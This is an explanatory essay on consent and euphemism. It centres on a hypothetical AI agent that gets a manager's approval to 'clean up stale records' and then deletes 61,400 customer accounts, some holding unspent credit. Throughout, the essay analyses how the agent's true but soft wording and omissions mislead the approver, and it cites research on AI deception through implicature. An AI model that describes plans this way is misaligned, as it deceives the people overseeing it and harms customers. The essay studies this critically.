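# Whether approval of a euphemistically described plan counts as consent

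## What is at issue when someone approves a plan described in soft words?

Approval of a euphemistically described plan is a problem in the ethics and law of consent. One person describes a plan in mild or general words, another approves it, and the plan turns out to do something the words did not bring to mind. The description may use a euphemism, a mild expression that hides what is unwelcome about an action ("clean up" for "delete"). Or it may use a generic term, which is accurate but also covers far more harmless things ("records" for customer accounts). Neither is necessarily a lie, and people disagree afterwards about whether the approval covered what happened and who is responsible for the damage.

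The problem is an old one in medicine, contracts and government. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands and changing files, have made it routine, because many of them ask a human for approval before they act. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

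Those commands were obviously dangerous, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of soft wording. It does show that a click proves little about what the person understood. Anthropic has since made an automated check, rather than a human click, the default on most of its subscription plans. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include a mass deletion of customer data.

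### One click, three managers

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to manage its data storage. The agent sends a manager this request: "Clean up stale records to free storage." Next to the request are an Approve button and a link to the full command. The command deletes 61,400 customer accounts that have had no login for 24 months, along with their order histories. Of these accounts, 2,300 hold unspent credit. Backups are erased after seven days. The manager clicks Approve and the agent runs the command.

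Now vary what lies behind the click.

1. The manager takes "stale records" to mean duplicates and temporary entries, the leftovers that any database collects.
2. The manager's team has long used "stale records" for dormant customer accounts, and the manager knows the usage.
3. The manager suspects that customer data is included and does not open the details.

The request, the command and the loss are the same in all three. The case is also realistic. At Anthropic, the automated check stopped an agent that had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

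The case for consent is that the manager was a competent adult who was free to refuse, could see the full command with one click, and said yes to a request in which every word was true. The case against is that nobody can permit what they do not know they are being asked to permit, and an ordinary reader of the request would not think of 61,400 customers.

Both arguments sound right, partly because they are about different things. The argument for consent is based on the outward yes and the fairness of relying on it, while the argument against is based on what the person understood themselves to be approving. Whether the two really conflict depends on what consent does.

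### What consent does, and for whom

An approval is an outward act of saying yes, such as a click, a signature or a nod. Consent is a permission that releases someone from a duty. *Consent* (Dougherty 2021) treats this release as central to the idea, and everyday cases support that view. A neighbour who drives off in your car wrongs you unless you gave permission. In the storage case, the company is entitled to have its data left alone, and a human contractor hired to tidy the database would owe it a duty not to destroy that data without permission. The Approve button is meant to lift that duty, which falls on whoever supplies or runs the AI system if the system itself cannot owe duties.

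Consent may have a clear content and still permit nothing. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, separates the content of an act of consent from what it permits. Suppose two people jointly own something, and one agrees to lend it to a friend, but neither the lender nor the friend knows that the other owner has already sold it. It is clear what the lender agreed to, but the agreement permits nothing because the lender no longer had the power to permit it. A signature obtained by a death threat also permits nothing. So even if it is clear what the manager approved, that does not establish that the approval released the agent from any obligation.

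According to *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to someone else's act "under a certain description". For example, a man consents to a physician's touching him as part of a cancer examination. The same act can have several descriptions, and the command in the example both tidies a database and destroys customer data. Consenting to the tidying does not by itself mean consenting to the destruction, because consent, like belief, has what philosophers call referential opacity, which means that a person can hold the attitude toward one description of a thing without holding it toward another.

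A further complication is that the data are not the manager's. The manager approves the plan on behalf of the company, which is the principal, the party for whom the agent acts. Manson contrasts the consent individuals give over their own bodies and belongings with the consent an official gives to the building of a house. A homeowner may let a guest in for good reasons, for bad ones or on a whim, but the official has the power to consent only because of the post, and must use it to check that the plans meet the criteria. The manager looks more like the official. If company policy reserved the deletion of accounts to someone else, even a manager who had read every line of the command might not have given the company's consent.

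### Authorization

Clicking Approve can give authorization as well as consent. Authorization grants someone the power to act on the principal's behalf, and it can make the act count as the principal's own in dealings with others. According to *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026), consent removes a constraint, while authorization transfers a capacity. An owner who lets a friend use the garden removes a constraint, but the friend's barbecue is still the friend's. If the owner has an estate agent sell the house, the sale is the owner's, and the buyer can hold the owner to it.

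Consent and authorization are not always treated as separate. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) makes authorization the core of informed consent. On its account, a patient who merely gives in to a doctor's order has assented but has not authorized anything. To authorize something is to take responsibility for it and give someone else the authority to carry it out, and a person must understand that the act does this. Technical standards also combine the two terms, with less argument, and in practice users express both with a single button. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, requires that users "explicitly consent to and understand" all data access and operations, and adds that they should understand what a tool does before "authorizing" its use.

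In the storage case, consent determines whether the agent, or the firm behind it, wronged the company by destroying its data. Authorization bears on whether outsiders can treat the deletion as the company's act. A customer whose order history was deleted will want to know whether the company did it, and may not care much what the manager took "stale" to mean.

### Why the company cannot waive its customers' claims

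Even a manager who understood everything could have released the agent only from duties owed to the company. This follows from the structure of rights, which *Rights*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes in the terms of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. A claim corresponds to a duty owed to whoever holds the claim. The company has a claim that others not damage its database, so everyone else owes the company a duty not to damage it. A power is the ability to change such claims and duties. The company has the power to waive its claim over its database, just as the owner of a computer may let someone else use it. An immunity is protection against another's power. Only the owner can waive the owner's claim, so a stranger cannot waive it by announcing that anyone may use the computer.

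The customers who hold the 2,300 accounts with unspent credit have a claim against the company that it honour the credit. The company has the corresponding duty, and a debtor cannot forgive its own debt. The customers could give the company the power to cancel their claims, for instance by accepting terms under which credit lapses after two years. Unless they do, they have an immunity, which means the company cannot cancel their claims. If the company deletes the entries, it still owes money to 2,300 people, but it may be unable to identify them once the backup has gone.

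Authorization has the same limit. Garcia-Godinez argues that a principal can authorize only what it has the standing to do itself, so someone who does not own a house cannot empower an estate agent to sell it. A company with no power to cancel its customers' credit therefore cannot authorize an agent to do so. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent governs an AI agent's effects on people who never dealt with it. For the credit holders, part of the answer is clearly that the manager's consent does not.

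Whether the manager consented therefore matters only for the company's own loss (its data, its sales history, and its chance of winning the customers back). Even if the manager did consent, the customers would still have the same complaint.

### Informed consent

A sincere yes does not always permit the act it approves. Medical ethics has the most fully developed account of when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that "informed consent" is short for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by a person with the capacity to decide. When all three conditions hold to a sufficient degree, the consent is valid, meaning it permits the act.

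Two of the three conditions are easily met here, because the manager is a competent adult and nobody threatened anything. The dispute is about the third, information, which includes both disclosure and comprehension. Faden and Beauchamp list these separately. The agent arguably disclosed the command, since it was available behind a link. In the first version, the manager plainly did not comprehend it. Even in the second, where the manager knows that "stale records" means dormant customers, the manager could not learn about the credit or the seven days from that phrase.

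Faden and Beauchamp also warn that "informed consent" has two meanings, and that a decision can meet one without meeting the other. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes something. The second is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of an institution. In their example, a nineteen-year-old named Carol decides, after long discussion, to give a kidney to her twin sister. Her decision is clearly an autonomous authorization, but it is not effective consent because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one.

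The storage case may be the reverse of Carol's. Suppose the company requires a manager to click Approve before any deletion. The click satisfies that rule, and the log will show that it did, but the log can't show whether anyone who substantially understood the deletion authorized it.

A consent standard made for surgery seems to suit data storage only if its demands depend on the stakes. Hospitals don't use a full consent procedure for an ordinary blood draw, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a sliding scale on which the demands rise with the risk and impact of the intervention. On such a scale, destroying 61,400 accounts beyond recovery needs far more explanation than clearing temporary files, which needs almost none. Soft wording interferes with this scaling. The manager uses the description to judge how much care the request deserves, so leaving out the stakes also removes the reason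 to ask for more information.

### Four questions in one word

When people argue over whether the manager "approved" the deletion, they may be arguing about any of four things. Dougherty names the first three as established topics in the philosophy of consent, and the fourth goes beyond that field.

1. Was there a yes? Some philosophers hold that consent is a state of mind, others that it needs outward behaviour, but the manager's click leaves little room for doubt that an outward yes occurred. With AI agents this is not always so. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, by Anthropic's count, start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and then nobody says yes to the particular act at all.

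2. What did it cover? This is the scope of consent, the range of actions that a given consent permits. Consent to surgery on an ear, in Manson's example, is not consent to surgery on a foot. Here the boundary is harder to find. People can authorize narrowly, for one exact procedure, or broadly, within general guidelines, as Faden and Beauchamp point out, and "clean up stale records" could be heard as either.

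3. Was it valid? Validity differs from scope, and the difference has practical effects. If the manager's yes was valid but narrow, the agent was free to delete duplicates and went wrong only when it reached the accounts. If it was invalid, the agent had no permission to delete even the duplicates.

4. Who answers for the result? Blame for a wrong and the duty to make good a loss can fall on different parties, and either can fall on someone who never consented to anything. The candidates include the manager, the company and the firm that supplied the agent.

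*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people who work with agents care whether the system allows an action, but also whether it matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. A log entry that reads "approved" records only that someone said yes. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

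The main question differs across the three versions of the example. If the manager was thinking of duplicates, the obvious dispute is over scope. If the team shares a usage, it is much harder to argue that the accounts fell outside the request, and the dispute shifts to validity, that is, whether the manager knew enough without knowing about the credit and the backup. A manager who suspected but did not look can't easily plead ignorance on scope or validity, so responsibility becomes more prominent. The fourth question does not depend on the other three, because 2,300 customers are still owed their credit even if the approval never covered the accounts.

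## Does consent to an act under one description cover the same act under another?

The agent's single command tidied a database and destroyed customer accounts, but the request described only the tidying. Philosophers first studied the difference between an act and its descriptions in work on intention, and later applied the results to consent.

### One event, many descriptions

Later writers usually start from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's account in *Intention* (1957). She held that the same action can have many descriptions, and that the person acting may know of it under some and not others. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reprints her example of a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a great deal of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank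 without knowing that it belongs to Smith. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can answer that he didn't know he was. If that's true, he had no reason for sawing Smith's plank.

Sometimes a person doesn't know about a part of what they are doing, as when a man knows he is sawing a plank but doesn't notice the squeak. If he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's, he is instead missing another description of the same act, since sawing Smith's plank and sawing the plank in front of him are one act. Both kinds of ignorance can occur in the storage case. A manager who knew that the accounts would be removed, but not that the order histories would be removed with them, would have missed a part that the agent could have left out. The manager who was thinking of duplicates missed something the agent could not have left out, because the stale records in this database were the customer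 accounts. Oedipus was ignorant in this second way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention*, a person can strike someone intentionally and strike their own father unintentionally with a single blow.

Some descriptions of an action are connected by purpose. In another of Anscombe's cases, a man pumps drinking water into a house. Someone has poisoned the source to kill the party chiefs who live there, and has told him so. The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. Anscombe treats this as one action with a series of descriptions, each giving the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. The pump also clicks out a rhythm, but he does nothing in order to produce it, so it isn't part of the series. Similarly, the agent ran the command to delete the accounts, and deleted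 the accounts to free storage. The request stated the final purpose plainly but used a soft phrase for deleting the accounts, which was the only step from which a reader could have learned about customers.

Anscombe opposed Oxford's award of an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Haldane traces her book *Intention* to her belief that Truman's defenders had misunderstood the nature of his actions. A person moving a hand may intentionally be directing the death of others. The manager also moved a hand to click Approve, and what else the manager knowingly did by clicking depends on which descriptions of the act the manager was aware of.

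Anscombe wrote a 1979 paper, collected in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, because readers often misunderstood the phrase "under a description." Some took an action-under-a-description to be a special sort of object, and she replied that there are no such objects. Someone who puts a book down on a table, and so onto a puddle of ink, performs one action. It is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second, which is no more contradictory than Socrates being taller than Theaetetus and not taller than Plato. The phrase limits only what we say about the person's attitude. "What happens happens under every description that is true of it," she wrote, even if nobody knew of it or wanted it under some of them. So the accounts were destroyed whatever the manager was thinking, though the manager may have approved the act under only some of its descriptions.

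This applies even if the manager had no particular words in mind. In Anscombe's example, a bird lands on a twig to reach some seed, not knowing that the twig is covered in bird-lime. The bird meant to land on the twig but did not mean to land on the lime, though it has no language to draw the distinction in. Similarly, the manager need only have taken the agent to be deleting duplicates, even without thinking of the word "duplicates".

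Philosophers disagree about how to count actions. For Anscombe, the man who beheaded Charles I killed and executed him without doing anything further. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher of action, held that when someone says hello loudly, saying hello and saying it loudly are two acts. He pointed out that if John shoots Jim, pulling the trigger makes the gun go off, but it sounds bizarre to say that killing Jim does. Anscombe answered that some descriptions become true of an act only later. Pulling the trigger can be described as a killing only once Jim dies, much as a father can be described as a grandfather only once a grandchild is born.

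The seven-day backup gives the storage case the same feature. On the third day the company could still have restored the accounts, so nobody could truly say that the agent had destroyed them for good. By the eighth day it was true that the same command had destroyed them for good. On Goldman's way of counting acts, the question about consent becomes whether permission for one act extends to another act that comes with it, which is no easier to answer.

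Consent and intention can differ, though. Anscombe imagines the man at the pump knowing about the poison but saying that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. That answer does not fit her definition of intentional action, although she then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say. A manager who knew that "stale records" meant dormant customer accounts, and cared only about the storage, did not aim to lose the accounts, but it would be strange to conclude that the manager didn't permit the loss. Consent depends more on what the approver believes the act is than on what the approver wants from it.

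### O'Neill's argument from opacity

The philosopher Onora O'Neill brought these ideas into medical ethics. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she classes consent as a propositional attitude, which is an attitude toward a proposition, such as belief, hope or expectation. On this view, a patient consents primarily to a proposition that describes what the surgeon will do, rather than to the surgery itself.

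O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that consent, like belief, is opaque. If A entails B, someone who consents to A without seeing the entailment need not consent to B. If C is well known to cause D, someone who consents to C without knowing this need not consent to D. Consent to one proposition also does not automatically extend to a logically equivalent one. People commonly assume that consent extends in all of these ways, and according to O'Neill, even those who campaign for more specific consent forms assume it.

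Each failure can occur in the storage case. Suppose the agent had made a franker request, and the manager had approved "delete every account with no login for 24 months". This entails deleting every such account that holds unspent credit. A manager who had never wondered whether dormant customers might have credit would have consented to the deletion as worded but had no attitude toward deleting accounts with credit.

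Logical equivalence between two descriptions also doesn't guarantee that consent to one covers the other. Anyone who carries out the instruction "keep the accounts with a login in the past 24 months, and no others" also carries out "delete the accounts without a login in the past 24 months, and no others", and vice versa. But a manager might approve the "keep" wording at a glance and stop to think at the "delete" wording.

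A person needs causal knowledge to connect an act to its effects. When the backups expired, the loss became permanent, and the company may no longer have been able to tell whom it owed. If the manager didn't know the backup schedule, then on O'Neill's argument the manager did not consent to either result, even if the company's engineers knew the schedule well.

O'Neill's 2001 paper adds that consent does not transfer to the more specific aspects of what someone has consented to. This is the failure that matters most for a generic term such as "records". Her later paper illustrates the opacity of consent with Alder Hey, an English children's hospital where some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue but objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill concluded that "as a point of logic the parents were right", even though organs are made of tissue.

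They were, but the logic is simpler than her argument suggests. Removing an organ entails removing tissue, but not the reverse. Even a parent who worked out everything the agreed wording entailed would not have concluded that organs would be removed. Likewise, deleting customer accounts entails deleting records, but someone can delete records without deleting any accounts. So the manager who was thinking of duplicates didn't overlook anything that the words entailed.

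However, permission often extends from the general to the particular. A host who tells a guest to take an apple from the bowl has permitted the guest to take whichever one they choose, even though the host never thought about that particular apple. A hospital could similarly argue that permission to remove tissue covers any tissue, including a whole organ. The point of logic shows that the parents had not agreed to the removal of organs, but a further argument is needed to show that the hospital lacked permission.

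O'Neill also holds that consent to a description that is "economical with the truth" may be misdirected and so fail to make the act legitimate. This objection is separate from opacity, which limits consent even when a description is accurate and frank. A manager misled by "clean up" could raise both.

Some people reply that consent to the rest is implied, but O'Neill thinks this covers too much, because it threatens to count everything a person doesn't actively refuse as something they consented to. People stay silent because they didn't notice, are idle, or fear the consequences of objecting. The manager who was thinking of duplicates did not open the link to the full command, and there is no reason to treat that silence as consent to what the command contained.

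### The Scottish syringe

O'Neill accepts that people properly consent to "rather little", and that consent can therefore justify rather little. Taken strictly, though, her argument implies that consent justifies almost nothing. She says herself that descriptions of an act can be expanded endlessly, so if permission covered only the descriptions a person had in mind, every act would go beyond what anyone had permitted. Her solution is to let people ask for as much further detail as they want. This protects them from deception, but it doesn't explain how permission can cover the details nobody asked for.

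In *The Scope of Consent*, Manson gives the example of a patient who consents to a clinician's taking blood, which the clinician does with a syringe made in Scotland. The patient doesn't know where the syringe was made, so cannot have intended to permit the taking of blood with a Scottish syringe. Yet nobody thinks the clinician has wronged the patient.

In reply, Manson distinguishes agreeing to something from permitting it. People cannot agree to something they don't know about, so the patient did not agree to a Scottish syringe. But people can permit something they did not agree to. By agreeing to a blood test, the patient permitted an act that was in fact a blood test with a Scottish syringe.

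This is possible because consent permits types of act. Someone who lends a camera permits the borrower to take it whether the borrower's tie has eagles or beagles on it. A customer who asks for five red apples leaves open which five, but has not asked for green ones. Manson describes such permissions as "open-but-bounded". A person who gives a sample to a biobank, a store of human samples for future research, can permit studies that nobody has yet thought of. The same consent does not permit the biobank to sell the person's data or pass it to the police.

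Manson considers it inadequate to say that consent covers an unknown feature of an act if knowing about it would not have changed the decision. In his counterexample, a woman consents to casual sex with a man who, unknown to her, takes it as a sign of commitment and then pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known all the facts, but her ignorance does not void her consent.

His own answer draws on work by the legal theorist Heidi Hurd and borrows the criminal law's idea of a guilty mind. Suppose someone turns on a bedroom light, unaware that a terrorist has wired the switch to a bomb beneath a school. The act is a killing, but the person isn't to blame for it, because blame depends on what the person believed and intended. Blame also depends on what the rules forbid. Asking whether someone had a guilty mind about using a Scottish object makes no sense, because no rule forbids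 using one, whereas there is a rule against puncturing another person's skin.

Consent depends on the same background rules. The patient must know that the clinician will do something that would breach the patient's rights without permission, and must intend to make an exception for it. The patient does not need to know the syringe's weight, length or where it was made. Using a Scottish syringe is wrong only when the act is also wrong under another description, such as puncturing a person who has not consented.

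On this account, an act falls within the scope of consent if it meets these conditions:

- It is of a type that would be forbidden without consent.
- The person consenting has the power to permit it.
- The person intends to permit acts of that type.
- The one who does it is someone to whom the person intends to give permission.

Manson then supposes that the patient has a phobia of anything Scottish touching their skin. If the patient says so and rules out Scottish syringes, the syringe's origin begins to matter, although no general rule mentions it. A clinician who knows that the syringe is Scottish must not use it, and one who doesn't know where it was made must wait until she knows that it isn't Scottish.

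But suppose the patient could easily have mentioned the phobia and said nothing. Philosophers who regard consent as a state of mind would say the clinician wrongs the patient by using the syringe, though perhaps blamelessly. Those who think consent requires an outward act would say she doesn't wrong the patient. They can point out that a person who promises to help clean a friend's car, while silently adding "but only if there is a total eclipse today", has still promised to help. Manson offers this comparison with promises as an illustration and does not try to settle the dispute.

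### Applying both views to the storage request

Suppose the agent could have used either of two database tools to make the deletion. The manager wasn't thinking about tools, so on a strict reading of O'Neill's argument the manager did not consent to the use of either. Even if that is true, it is no ground for complaint, because once the agent has permission to delete something, choosing one tool over the other breaches no further duty to the company. Manson's account explains this, and opacity alone does not.

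The choice of tool could also matter on this account. If the manager had replied "yes, but only with the tool that keeps an undo log", the agent would have exceeded its permission by using the other tool. If the agent could not tell which tool kept the log, it should have waited until it could.

Destroying customer data is different, because anyone who did it without permission would wrong the company. The manager who was thinking of duplicates did not have this kind of act in mind, so on both views the manager did not consent to it. The obvious defence is that no approver can foresee every feature of a command. This is a good reply to O'Neill's argument taken strictly, since the manager did not know which tool would be used either. It does not answer Manson, who only requires the approver to have in mind the features that would breach a duty.

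The two views differ on the manager who knew that customer accounts would be deleted but did not know about the credit or the backups. O'Neill's argument implies that this manager did not consent to a permanent loss or to deleting the accounts of customers who were owed money. Manson's implies that the answer depends on whether these are separate kinds of wrong to the company or only unknown facts about a deletion the manager had permitted. There is a good case for treating permanence as a separate kind. Manson's lender asks, "How long do you want it for?" because keeping a camera for good needs more permission than borrowing it for a week.

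It is more doubtful that the credit makes a relevant difference, because the duty to honour it is owed to the customers, not the company. Deleting an account with credit may just be a more expensive instance of deleting an account, as far as wronging the company goes.

The manager who suspected that customer data was included fits neither view well. Given that suspicion, ignorance can't be the whole reason for limiting the consent. But suspecting that an act is of a certain kind is different from intending to permit acts of that kind.

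Manson's account is about people who decide for themselves, so applying it to a manager requires adding that managers can give permission only as far as their post allows. The account also doesn't cover informed consent, so the deletion could fall within the scope of the knowing manager's consent even if that consent was not valid.

### How finely to divide the kinds of act

Whether the manager who was thinking of duplicates consented to the deletion depends on how finely we divide the acts that need permission. Deleting any of the company's data without permission would wrong the company, and this manager knew that the agent would delete some data and intended to allow that. If "deleting company data" is the relevant kind of act, the manager had it in mind. The fact that the data belonged to customer accounts would then be a detail the manager did not need to know, like the origin of the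 syringe. Manson's conditions alone do not rule out this reading.

Whether consent to an act under one description covers it under another depends partly on what the rights protect. Manson says that rights apply to distinct objects, and to distinct parts of the body, so consent to surgery on an ear does not extend to a foot. The owner of a car and a catapult can lend the car without lending the catapult. By the same reasoning, permission to delete duplicates is not permission to delete customer accounts.

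Consent can also be divided too finely. If each of the 61,400 accounts needed its own permission, nobody could approve a bulk deletion without thinking about every customer. People usually have something vaguer in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intentionally eats some jelly beans but does not intentionally eat any specific number of them. Similarly, a manager can permit the deletion of "the dormant accounts" without knowing how many there are. Yet a manager who pictured sixty accounts and lost 61,400 would have a fair complaint, and it is hard to say how large the number must be to justify one.

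Another problem is who gets to choose the description. Anscombe argued that contraceptive intercourse is a different kind of act from intercourse timed to avoid conception, even if both couples want to limit the size of their family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner objected in 1972 that she was picking the descriptions that gave her the outcome she wanted. They argued that the couple who time intercourse are also taking steps to achieve infertility, and that those steps are central to the act. The parties to the storage dispute could pick descriptions in the same way. The firm that supplied the agent would call the command routine maintenance, the company would call it the destruction of its customer data, and both descriptions would be true.

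One way to take this choice away from them is to rely on the conventions of language. *Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Ichikawa 2021) discusses sex obtained by deception and argues that in some cases the consent is valid but is not consent to the sex act that took place. Semantic conventions help explain why secretly removing a condom has this effect and a white lie does not. Someone who thinks consent is purely a state of mind would look instead to the approver's intentions, however unusual. A third possibility is to use the rules already in force between the parties. If a company requires separate permission to delete temporary files, internal records and customer data, it has already decided that permission to delete one kind does not cover the others, at least for people who know the categories.

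Even without an agreed method, some cases are clear. In her pamphlet against Truman's degree, which God and the Good Life also reprints, Anscombe called it absurd to argue that no line should be drawn because an exact line is impossible. She wrote that some things are well to one side of the line, wherever it is. Any division that a retailer would have reason to use would clearly separate duplicates from customer accounts, because the retailer would lose customers by losing the accounts but would lose nothing of value with the duplicates. Accounts with credit and accounts without it are much more alike, so whether to separate them is a harder question. The agent could have avoided it by mentioning the credit in its request.

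## How can a description mislead when every word in it is true?

The manager who was thinking of duplicates formed a false belief from the agent's request, although the request contained no false statement. Philosophers call this misleading rather than lying. A speaker can mislead by choosing a particular word, leaving something out, or both.

### Five ways to describe a deletion badly

Suppose again that an agent plans to delete the 61,400 dormant accounts. It could word its request badly in at least five ways.

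- It could lie: "Delete duplicate entries only." The command itself shows that this is false.
- It could omit something: "Delete customer accounts with no login for 24 months." This is frank about the act, but the manager learns nothing about the unspent credit or the backups.
- It could use a euphemism that both sides decode. In a company where everyone knows that "retiring" an account means erasing it, "retire the dormant accounts" is only a politer way to ask for the same permission.
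- It could use a euphemism that the hearer does not decode. A manager who joined last week might read "retire the dormant accounts" and suppose that the agent will move them to an archive.
- It could use a true term that is generic or technical, such as "delete old data" or "purge rows that fail the activity filter". "Old data" covers far more than customer accounts, and the other phrase is informative only to people who know the filter.

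The word "retire" appears twice in the list because whether a euphemism misleads depends on who hears it. *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* gives the everyday examples of employers letting people go and vets putting animals to sleep. An adult who agrees to have a dying dog put to sleep knows that the dog will not wake up, but a small child may not know this.

The Oxford English Dictionary, quoted in Jing-Schmidt's *Euphemism*, contrasts a euphemism with the harsher term that "would more precisely designate what is intended", so a euphemism is usually less precise as well as more pleasant. According to *Pragmatics in language change and lexical creativity*, people form euphemisms by replacing a specific word with a general one, using technical jargon, or leaving the thing out completely. The categories in the list therefore overlap. Someone who writes "records" to avoid writing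 "customers" is softening the description, but an engineer who calls every entry in every table a record isn't. The reader usually can't tell which happened, and may end up with the same false belief either way.

### "Clean up", "stale" and "records"

Each of the three main terms in the storage request leaves out something different.

"Clean up" doesn't specify which operation will be performed. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, gives "clean up my Gmail" as an example of an ambiguous instruction, because it could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe. An agent passes if it asks which one the user means or sets out the options, and fails if it silently picks one and carries it out. In the storage case, the agent used the phrase to a person. It had already settled on deletion when it wrote the command, so it could have avoided the ambiguity by saying "delete".

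"Stale" leaves out the value of the data. The command only checked whether a customer had logged in during the past 24 months. A customer's order history can be accurate and useful however long ago they last logged in, and some of these accounts recorded money that the company owed. Of the three terms, "stale" is the closest to being false. It is true only in the sense of "unused for a long time", and many readers will take it to mean "of no further use" as well.

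"Records" is a generic technical term that doesn't specify whose data it is. In database work, any entry in a table is a record, whether it holds a temporary session, an error log or a customer's account.

Replacing one term at a time in "clean up stale records" shows how the terms reinforce each other. With "delete stale records," the manager knows that the agent will destroy something, but the records still sound like leftovers. With "clean up stale customer accounts," the manager knows that customers are involved but might expect the agent to merge duplicates or correct old addresses. With "clean up records with no login for 24 months," the manager could infer that the records belong to people, but only by noticing that temporary entries don't log in. The harmless reading of each term makes the harmless readings of the others more likely, so a manager alerted by one frank term may still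 be misled by the other two.

The request therefore fits several items on the list. It uses a generic term and a euphemism that the manager who was thinking of duplicates did not decode. It also omits facts, such as the credit, that no wording for the act itself would have conveyed.

### What a mild word conveys

The standard explanation of how people convey more than they say comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. He thought conversation is normally cooperative, and he described the cooperation in four groups of maxims:

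- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hearers assume that a speaker is following these maxims and draw whatever conclusions that assumption requires. In one of Grice's examples, someone says that a man is meeting a woman this evening, and the hearer concludes that she is not his wife, mother or sister. The word "woman" would be true of any of them, but if she were his wife, the speaker would have said so.

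"Records" works in the same way. The manager's reasoning, if anyone spelled it out, would go like this:

1. The agent is asking for permission, so the request should include whatever matters most to the decision.
2. Destroying customer accounts would matter a great deal.
3. It would have been easy to mention. "Delete dormant customer accounts" is four words long, and so is "clean up stale records".
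4. The agent didn't mention it, so the plan presumably does nothing of the kind.

People draw such conclusions without going through the steps, so a mild or general word gives the manager a reason to believe that no customers are affected.

Sometimes a speaker wants the hearer to notice that something is missing. Grice imagines a teacher who recommends a student for a philosophy post by writing only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader knows what such a letter should contain, notices the gap and understands that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice contrasts this with quietly breaking a maxim of conversation, which is liable to mislead. The storage request does this quietly, because "clean up stale records" is a normal description of routine maintenance. A strange phrase such as "rationalize the legacy relationship layer" might have made the manager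 ask what it meant.

A general word can also imply that the speaker doesn't know anything more specific. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives and is told "somewhere in the South of France", which implies that the speaker doesn't know the town. A contractor who hadn't yet looked inside the database might say "stale records" for this reason. The agent had already written a command that selected customer accounts, so ignorance can't explain its choice of words.

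Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. "Clean up stale records, including customer accounts" makes sense, so "no customers are affected" was never part of what "clean up stale records" meant, and the agent's supplier can point out afterwards that nobody said it. Lee and Pinker argue in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* that people speak indirectly to gain this kind of deniability when they can't tell whether the hearer is cooperative. A driver who hints at a bribe hopes that a corrupt police officer will understand and that an honest one will ignore the hint. With a euphemism, insiders can likewise understand the plan while others approve something more innocent.

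People expect a summary to contain the most important points, so a mild one gives them little reason to open the details. This is a reply to the objection that Grice doesn't apply here because the full command was available behind a link. Those who object can also point out that speakers are not supposed to give more information than necessary, and that a request for approval has to be short.

It is also doubtful whether an AI agent means anything by its words in Grice's sense, which depends on what the speaker intends. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining deception as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, whether it comes from pursuing a goal or is a side effect of training. The paper distinguishes fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which true statements mislead through framing, selective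 emphasis or implicature. The manager's inference doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent either, only on the manager treating the request as cooperative.

How much a speaker needs to say depends on what the hearer already knows. A manager whose team calls dormant accounts "stale records" is not misled about the kind of data when an agent uses the phrase, but could still infer from the agent's silence that no customer was owed money and that the deletion would not soon become permanent.

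### Is misleading any better than lying?

Many people think misleading someone is less bad than lying to them. The usual argument is that a liar supplies the false belief, whereas a misled person draws their own conclusion and so shares the responsibility for it. In the storage case, the idea of duplicates came from the manager.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul rejects this argument in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In her example, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, and cooks her a meal with peanut oil. Frieda asks whether he put any peanuts in it. George truthfully answers that he put no peanuts in, and she eats the meal. Saul finds it absurd to think that George behaved even slightly better because he avoided lying. George is no less guilty if Frieda should have asked about oil as well, just as a thief is no less guilty if the victim was careless.

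Saul allows some exceptions. A witness in court may have more freedom to mislead than to lie, because a lawyer has the job of catching evasive answers. Saul also thinks that a person's choice between lying and misleading can reveal something about their character, even when neither act is better than the other. But asking for approval isn't much like testifying in court, because the manager relies on the agent for an account of the plan and isn't cross-examining an opponent.

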